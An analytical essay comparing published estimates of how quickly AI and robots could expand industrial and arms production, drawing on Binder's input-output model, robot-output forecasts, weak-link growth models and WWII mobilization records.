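*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the von Neumann rate for 398 American industries. It uses the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

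For every product, the calculation requires that

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment needed

Each term on the right adds up the needs of all industries. The von Neumann rate is the fastest growth at which the equation can hold for every product at once.

Binder assumes that robots and AI replace all workers but that factories otherwise keep their 2017 methods. The economy he models has no foreign trade and has already shifted to the mix of industries that grows fastest. The table gives its doubling time in years.

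| How long plants run | Labor is free | Robots cost $30,000 | Robots and computing cost ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours and output | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity during current hours | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Making labor free would shorten the doubling time by only about a month, because robots are already cheap compared with the work they could do. At $30 an hour, a robot working nonstop would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Robot factories and data centers together would account for only about 2 percent of economic output.

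Binder also writes that even a tenfold rise in these costs wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in his own figures the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the last column may be a better guide to the first few years than the one before it.

Equipment is the scarce input in this economy, so how long it runs matters more than the price of labor. Running machines for longer hours has the same effect as adding more of them. Robots could work nights and weekends, when many wartime plants stood idle.

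Several adjustments slow growth. Construction lags, the delays between committing resources to a plant and its first useful output, tie up equipment that could be making more equipment. With lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and with mining and fuel costs doubled, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of 1.2 years for an economy that runs its plants round the clock. Allowing for a plausible amount of consumption lengthens this to about 2.2 years. Oil is the one resource Binder expects to run short. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries and reinvested everything would double in about a year and a half, not counting construction lags.

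A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a one-product economy to show why lags matter more as growth speeds up:

λ = λ₀ × e^(−λτ)

Here λ₀ is the growth rate without a lag, τ is the lag in years and λ is the resulting growth rate. If λ₀ is 0.79, a half-year lag reduces λ to about 0.59 and lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to 14. If engineers then made all equipment twice as productive, the doubling time would fall to about eight and a half months rather than halving to seven.

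Binder thinks that better use of existing methods could bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months. Some of the gain would come from building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is of little use in an economy that doubles every year. American production methods of 1947 would also support growth more than twice as fast as those of 2017, because factories in 1947 used more workers and less equipment for each unit of output. Human labour made those methods expensive, but they would be an advantage if cheap robots did the work.

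### The slow first doubling

No existing economy has the right mix of industries for such growth. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent in the United States now. Basic metals make up 6.7 percent, compared with 0.6 percent, and construction makes up 19.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent. The United States is in much the same position as the two-product economy that began with 20 machines.

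Binder modeled the changeover with 71 broader industries. In the model, a planner decides where to invest while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Binder uses energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size because everything else depends on it.

| How long plants run | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples | Years until it reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
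| Current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Energy takes longest because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Free labor would shorten the first doubling only from 4.3 years to 4.1 years.

The figures in the table leave out construction lags. An average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four, which cancels most of the gain from running plants round the clock. If the lag is half a year and the country reinvests half of its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. With a one-year lag and 30 percent reinvested, it takes 6.7 years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them.

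A half-year lag is short by wartime standards, but it corresponds to a project that takes a full year. Builders commit materials gradually, so a year-long project ties them up for about six months on average. On that basis, the American bomber plants that took 18 months to produce an acceptable plane had a lag of about nine months. An automated economy with a nine-month lag would need roughly five years for its first doubling, even if it reinvested nearly everything it could.

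A government could increase arms production well before energy output doubled, because metals and machinery expand sooner. But steel that goes into missiles can't also go into new steel mills, so the earlier a country starts building weapons in quantity, the more slowly its capacity to build them will grow.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's tenfold estimate for human workers covers the stage before full automation. Forethought also used two methods to estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year.

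The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to about half that of its buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already had. Forethought thinks that AI management could make this two to four times faster, and that other adjustments roughly cancel out.

The second is based on how soon a robot's work could cover the cost of building it. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, could do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost covers only the use of existing factories, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require new factories within weeks. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to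 between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries add to the cost of a robot.

These results are close to Binder's, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. That method also leaves out mines and power plants, which need more equipment per dollar of output than most factories do. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says at one point that the first doublings could take a few years each. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but that is a poor guide to how fast it could grow, because today's robots can't do most jobs and demand for them is limited.

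### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière approached the problem from the other end, by counting the robots and parts that factories make now.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
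| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoids is hard to extrapolate, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would soar. To judge how fast output might respond, Denain and Rivière compared annual growth before and after earlier surges in demand. The last column below shows their growth figures as doubling times.

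| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Doubling time after, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 5 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 |
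| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 16 |

In the cases considered most comparable, the annual growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Synthetic rubber is well above that range because its producers started from almost nothing, and building the industry still took four years. If demand for humanoid robots took off at the end of 2027, the range implies that factories could be making 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

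The supply of parts suggests a lower figure. A humanoid needs precision gearboxes at its joints, which reduce a motor's speed and increase its turning force. The design that Denain and Rivière examined uses six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal gearboxes each year. That would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025, if nobody else bought any of the gearboxes. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many gearboxes each.

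Allowing for this and for the time it takes to build factories, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They think 5 million to 10 million is plausible if gearbox makers expand aggressively, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Labor to build the robot factories isn't much of an obstacle. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants, each the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 people could build them.

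These forecasts assume human management, as do the same report's factory building times, and they leave out robots that help make other robots. AI could therefore exceed the forecasts. Even 3 million humanoids would be a large addition to the world's workforce, since a robot working around the clock works about as many hours as four full-time employees. But most would arrive near the end of the three years, and they would have to be as capable as the people they replaced.

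### Scarce parts and imports

Binder's model also overstates how easily factories can switch products. His tables put gearboxes in a broad category with other industrial equipment, so the model in effect treats a factory that makes one product in the category as able to make any other. Real factories are less flexible, which is why some wartime plants were still waiting for machine tools when others had spare ones. An automated economy could likewise have plenty of excavators and too few gearboxes.

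Broad industry categories don't seem to exaggerate growth in the long run. When Binder used tables with only 45 industries, the American growth rate came out about 11 percent lower than with 398. But this test compares economies that already have the right mix of equipment, so it doesn't show how long the initial wait for a scarce part would be.

The best argument that scarce parts won't limit growth for long is that the industries making them are usually small, and small industries can grow very quickly, as American magnesium production did during the war. Gearboxes need great precision but no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output by 10 to 30 times by 2030. Computer chip production is harder to expand because chip plants need clean rooms and take a long time to start up. Data centers would make up only 0.5 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing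 economy, but a small share of output doesn't guarantee an easy expansion. Trucks couldn't run without tires in 1942, even though tires were a small part of a truck's cost.

Imports make the problem worse. Binder's calculation for the changeover lets existing trade continue but requires the country to make anything additional itself. He also repeated the long-run calculation for 17 other rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, doubling times averaged 1.3 years and ranged from about one year in France to 1.8 in Germany. The results suggest that industry needs roughly similar amounts of equipment in all these countries, but they don't show that Germany could make everything its factories now import.

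Some imports would be hard to replace. Magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, a metal that comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite magnets don't need it but are only about a tenth as powerful for their size. Gearbox makers, robot assemblers and their customers are clustered together in China, so China would begin with an advantage, while a Western country in conflict with it might have to build up its own suppliers first. Binder is right that many countries have enough raw materials for a huge industrial base, but the United States also had enough oil and grain to make synthetic rubber in 1941, and it still needed more than two years to make it in quantity.

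### Tasks that people still have to do

Many economists expect much slower growth because they doubt that machines will soon do everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe production as a chain of tasks in which output depends most on the weakest link. If machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

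[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that went to those tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means not very easily. If cognitive work accounts for a third of costs, doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by only 18 percent. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on a number that economists can't measure very precisely.

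If people still had to do one task in 20, the same formula gives a factor of about 3.6. For the same case, Binder concludes that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The results differ mostly because Binder moves the displaced workers into the remaining task, while the formula leaves that task as it was. If 20 workers had each done a different task and robots took over 19 of the tasks, all 20 people could do the last one and output could rise 20-fold.

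Binder's version makes more sense over several years, if people can learn the work and are willing to do it. Over a few months the formula may be more accurate, especially if the last task requires long training or if, as in wartime Seattle, few of the displaced workers take the new jobs.

Jones and Tonetti's full simulation lets workers move between tasks, but machines take over the tasks gradually. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes mathematically infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the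 weak links.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to these weak links. The camps also disagree about timing. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on the past pace, which they measured by asking an AI research tool what share of tasks machines had taken over by each date. They call this measurement "heroic," and halving the measured pace greatly changes some of their results. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, based on earlier automation than Jones expects.

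Binder avoids the problem by starting with full automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. That seems right, but it means his doubling times don't show whether or when the doubling will start. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly commented that his work shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

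Weak links in the whole economy needn't limit arms production. Jones and Tonetti say people may keep some jobs for decades, such as running a kindergarten or comforting a patient with dementia at night, but making missiles requires neither. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to the work a mobilization would involve. Arms programs also have their own weak links. If the military lets only a few hundred people certify rocket motors, the speed at which they work will limit the supply of missiles, however many robots the country builds.

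## How much shorter could an AI-run mobilization be?

By Gropman's dates, American munitions output peaked about 42 months after Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940. Suppose half of those months went on mental work such as design, planning and paperwork, and AI had done all of it ten times faster. Amdahl's law then gives

42 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 23 months

If the AI had done the mental work instantly, the buildup would still have taken 21 months. The table shows how that time changes with the AI's speed and the share of the work that is mental.

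| Mental share of the 42 months | Months if AI is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| 50% | 32 | 23 | 21 |
| 70% | 27 | 16 | 13 |

An AI that works ten times as fast as people saves much more than one that works twice as fast. But at ten times human speed, raising the mental share from 50 to 70 percent saves more than seven months, while making the AI infinitely fast saves only two months. Pimpale applies the same law to weapons research, where even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run its experiments.

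Some of the 42 months were spent on neither mental nor physical work. For the first 19 months, the country was at peace and had not fully committed to the buildup. Wanek puts defense spending at $3.6 billion in 1940 and $17.8 billion in 1941, and notes that the War Department's prewar plans did not provide for a large mobilization in peacetime. AI can't shorten that kind of delay by thinking faster. Counting from Pearl Harbor excludes the delay and gives a buildup of only two years, but it also leaves out much of the time spent building the factories.

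### When faster design saves nothing

These sums also ignore overlap between steps. Wartime builders, draftsmen and toolmakers worked at the same time, so the time saved depends on which group finished last. The illustrative project below combines durations from several wartime programs, and no real plant followed this schedule.

| Step | Months | Source of the figure | Can start after |
|---|---|---|---|
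| Prepare the site and put up the building | 5½ | Detroit tank arsenal | Contract |
| Finish the detailed drawings | 11 | Redesign of the Hampden's front fuselage | Contract |
| Obtain machine tools | 12 | Upper end of typical delivery times | Contract |
| Install the tools and make the first weapon | 3 | Detroit tank arsenal | Building, drawings and tools |
| Raise output to the full rate | 13 | Average for new aircraft plants | First weapon |

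The plant reaches full output after 28 months. An AI that made the drawings ten times faster would not shorten this, because the machine tools would still arrive in the twelfth month. The drawings make up about a quarter of the 44½ months of work in the table, so using Amdahl's law would wrongly give a saving of almost ten months.

| Change | Months to first weapon | Months to full output |
|---|---|---|
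| None | 15 | 28 |
| Drawings take 1 month | 15 | 28 |
| Machine tools take 8 months | 14 | 27 |
| Both | 11 | 24 |
| Both, and output rises twice as fast | 11 | 17½ |

Getting the tools four months sooner saves only one month on its own, because the plant then has to wait for drawings. If the drawings also arrive sooner, the plant saves all four months. A trial that introduced AI into one office at a time could therefore show almost no benefit, even if introducing it everywhere would save most of a year.

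The example assumes that the plant can order its tools before the drawings are finished. That works for ordinary lathes but not for special machines like the ones Ford designed for aircraft engines. If the plant couldn't order any tools until the drawings were finished, the project would take 39 months, and faster drawing would save ten of those months.

The new bomber plants give a rough idea of how much time an AI adviser could have saved during the war. Companies signed the construction contracts about nine months after Roosevelt's speech, and a new aircraft plant took an average of 31 months to reach full operation. The total of about 40 months is close to the 42 for munitions as a whole. If AI had cut the 31 months to 20, the total would have fallen to about 29.

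Even that is optimistic, because those plants would have needed aluminum in late 1942, a year before aluminum output peaked. AI would have had to speed up the smelters and power supply too. A saving of six months to a year seems more likely, which would put the peak about 30 to 36 months after the speech. The 23 months calculated from Amdahl's law seem unachievable for an AI adviser in 1940. Signing the contracts in June 1940 instead of the following February would have saved eight months without any AI.

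### Three ways to run a modern buildup

A modern government with AI might have few robots or already have millions. The ranges below are rough judgments of the time from the decision to mass-produce a weapon until its factories reach full output, at several times the present rate. They assume the government puts the weapon ahead of civilian goods and engineers have a working design.

| Case | Years to full output | Binding limit |
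|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labor with existing plant | 1–2 for simple weapons, 2–4 for complicated ones | Specialized plants and parts |
| AI with a large stock of robots | ¾–2 | Machine tools, parts and materials |
| AI that must build the robots first | 3–6 | Gearboxes and robot factories |

With AI-directed labor, the quickest way to expand arms production is to refit existing factories. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Wartime aircraft plants needed another 13 months to reach full output, and AI might halve that. The total is between one and two years, a reasonable estimate for drones, trucks and simple missiles.

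Interceptors would take longer because car plants can't cast rocket motors. Even with AI, a new Western motor plant might take 15 to 24 months to open and would then have to raise its output, for a total of two to three years. The range in the table includes another year for fixing faults found in flight tests. The slowest supplier would determine when interceptors could be finished. If the seekers took four years, motors from a plant that opened in two would be stored until the seekers were ready.

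In this case, preparing before the decision could save more time than working faster after it. Before the war, the War Department surveyed 25,000 factories and judged about 10,000 suitable for arms production. If the owners shared their records, an AI could repeat that survey machine by machine and keep a conversion plan for each plant up to date. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a pool of companies that would agree to switch to defense work when needed. Wanek likes the idea but thinks the proposed $131 million budget is far too small. He suggests that the companies make simple items themselves and supply parts for complicated ones.

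With a large stock of robots, factories would not need to find workers for night shifts, and those with parts to spare could go from one shift to three within weeks. Robots could also build new plants around the clock, perhaps matching the six to nine months that Denain and Rivière give for the fastest construction in China. Once one robot had learned a job, the others could copy its software, so output might reach the full rate in three months to a year. But three million extra robots would still need machine tools and seekers, which would run short as soon as the labor shortage eased.

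No country has such a stock. Wang, writing about a market study by the research firm Interact Analysis, puts world production of humanoid robots in 2025 at more than 20,000, somewhat above Denain and Rivière's estimate. Only about a tenth went into real-world applications, mostly small trials.

If a government had to build the robots first, it would need three years to reach production of millions of humanoids a year, on Denain and Rivière's timeline. AI management might shorten that to two years, while trouble with gearboxes could stretch it to four. Using the robots to expand arms production would then take another nine months to two years.

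### Weapons now or factories first?

A country in the third case could make weapons before it had the robots, but it would have to choose how much of its industry to put into weapons and how much into robots and factories. Suppose its plants can make 100 interceptors a year. It could start making them at once, or spend two years expanding and then put all of its enlarged capacity into interceptors.

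| Strategy | Interceptors after 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make interceptors from the start | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Expand first, capacity doubles every year | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Expand first, capacity doubles every 2 years | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Expand first, capacity doubles every 4 years | 141 | 283 | 424 |

Expanding capacity first is clearly better if capacity doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the country only breaks even after four years. If it doubles every four years, which is about what Binder expects for electricity, breaking even takes almost seven years. Machinery and metals should expand faster than electricity, so the doubling time for an arms program is probably between one and four years.

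The choice also depends on how soon a rival could respond. A government that expects countermeasures within two or three years has a strong reason to build weapons with its existing workers and plants, even if building robots first would give it a much larger fleet later.

### A billion robots in a year?

The fastest published forecasts are about robots, since robots could make everything else. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated how many the world's car factories could make by comparing weights:

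90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg = about 840 million robots a year

The 50 percent allows for losses in converting the factories. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, rounds the result to a billion robots a year and thinks the world might reach that output in under five years. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. Todd guesses that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could make the buildup two to ten times faster than any in history.

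Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed the estimate with Todd online. Kokotajlo thought that a human-run effort on the wartime model might multiply robot output by ten every year and reach a billion in about five years. He guessed that it would take about one year with a superintelligence in charge. The AI could study every car and robot maker's data and produce a plan for refitting factories within a week. Six months later, the factories would be making robots at a rate of a million a year. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speedup sounded plausible, but he pointed out that wartime industry never grew tenfold a year for five years.

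The wartime figures support Todd's doubt. American output of combat munitions grew about 4.4-fold in its best year and 28-fold between 1940 and 1944. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion means multiplying output by 100,000. That would take 7.7 years at the rate American tank production grew after demand surged, and about 11 years at the rate for fighter planes. Dividing by five gives one and a half to a little over two years, but only if growth could continue at those rates for that long, which it didn't in the war.

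The fivefold speedup is harder to justify. Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to remove 80 percent of the time on the critical path. If it can speed up only half of that time, it can at most double the overall speed. Kokotajlo answers arguments about bottlenecks by pointing out that SpaceX seems to work about five times faster than Blue Origin, though both face the same physics. This is a good point because engineers can also change what is on the critical path, by designing out a scarce part or choosing a process that needs less equipment. But SpaceX had years to find those shortcuts, and it launches only hundreds of rockets, while an arms buildup could require hundreds of millions of items.

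A billion humanoid robots a year would need six billion planetary gearboxes, or 2,000 times present output, if each robot had six, as in the design that Denain and Rivière studied. Comparing robots with cars by weight hides this problem, because a kilogram of car body is much easier to make than a kilogram of gearbox. Kokotajlo expects the first robots to be crude, and they might have to stay plugged in, work slowly and wear out after a year. Simpler robots would need fewer precise parts, but probably not thousands of times fewer.

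Kokotajlo later co-wrote a scenario with a much lower figure. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and directs factories in special economic zones, where governments waive most regulations. Human workers follow its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. A billion a year would be about 80 times that rate, but a million a month is still far more than Denain and Rivière expect so soon.

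Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). If officials in the 1940s could convert American industry in three years, a superintelligence might do it in one, though Alexander is himself skeptical of this. His main example is Ford's Willow Run plant, which he credits with making a bomber an hour three years after the government's request, although its best month came 44 months after the decision. He attributes the plant's speed to money, government support, talented people and Ford's existing capacity. A superintelligence would supply the talent directly, and Alexander expects it to get the other three because investors would be eager and governments would fear falling behind.

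A reader who commented on Todd's post guessed that robots would take much longer, needing 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. He argued that humanoids resemble medical robots and chipmaking equipment more than cars, because their joints need fine tolerances and careful calibration. He gave no calculation, but many machines in wartime car factories did prove too specialized for new products.

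The timeline also depends on whether hardware or software limits today's robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans toward software. If she is right, better AI could make many existing designs useful at once, and factories could start mass-producing them immediately. If hands and joints need years of development, the fast forecasts assume too early a start.

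### What the estimates assume

The published times measure different things, so the shortest isn't necessarily the boldest.

| Source | What gets built | Time | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A billion robots a year | About 1 year after superintelligence | AI speeds up almost every step fivefold |
| *AI 2027* | A million robots a month | About 1 year after superintelligence | Governments waive rules and factories convert quickly |
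| Todd | A billion robots a year | Under 5 years, or 17 if output only doubles yearly | Car factories can make robots |
| Forethought | Ten times present physical output | A few years | Human workers gain greatly from AI instructions |
| Pimpale | A force able to disarm a rival | 2–5 years | One side has a sufficient lead in AI |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year | 3 years | People manage the work |
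| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | A national missile defense | 3 years or more | Construction remains slow |
| Binder | Twice present electricity output | About 4 years | Production methods stay as they are |

Binder's and Kokotajlo's forecasts look furthest apart, in large part because they count different things. Binder expects annual robot output to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is close to the forecast in *AI 2027*. But Binder rules out superintelligence and new technology, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast depends on both.

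Denain and Rivière disagree with *AI 2027* mostly about the first year. They expect factories to spend much of it preparing, so three years of effort would yield about two years of full-speed production. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence shortens that preparation to months. How quickly a Western country could mobilize then depends heavily on whether it can refit car plants or has to build new ones.

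Critics have called Forethought's estimate of a tenfold gain from human workers both too high and too low. One commenter on the paper, drawing on an argument by David Manheim, thinks it could be far too low because the best workers may be many times better than the average. This is more plausible for engineers than for workers whose machines set their pace.

### Could a modern country beat the wartime record?

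Kokotajlo treats a somewhat faster version of the wartime surge as the slowest buildup a superintelligence would manage. A modern mobilization could plausibly beat the wartime record, because the United States spent 19 months rearming while still at peace, kept making cars until early 1942 and left many machines idle at night and on weekends. A country that committed fully from the first day could save most of a year even without AI. Computer-controlled machine tools would also let factories switch products faster.

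But the wartime surge had advantages that more spending can't easily recreate, including millions of unemployed workers and factories that no enemy bombed. A rival that feared for its nuclear forces might sabotage a modern buildup or attack its software. CSBA, the defense research institute that published Wanek's study, warns that the conditions behind the wartime buildup "are long gone," though it also sees parallels with today, including small munitions stockpiles and the danger of war in several regions at once. American industry has not faced the pressure of a long, large war since 1945, according to the Defense Science Board's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2026), so nobody knows how modern suppliers would cope.

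Modern weapons also take longer to develop. The U.S. Army's *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base* puts the time to deliver a new capability at nearly 12 years, about three times as long as the B-29 took from the request for designs to its first raid. Much of that time probably goes to budgets, reviews and competitions that a frightened government could skip, as Britain did in the war. The rest reflects harder engineering and more testing, and AI would help mainly with the engineering.

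The plan to make 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year would roughly triple output under a seven-year deal. If AI halved that time, the expansion would still take three and a half years, as long as the whole American buildup from Roosevelt's speech to peak output. But the deal sets a peacetime schedule, while the American buildup included two years of war. A government at war would pay for more suppliers and put them on three shifts, so it could probably move faster than the deal requires even without AI.
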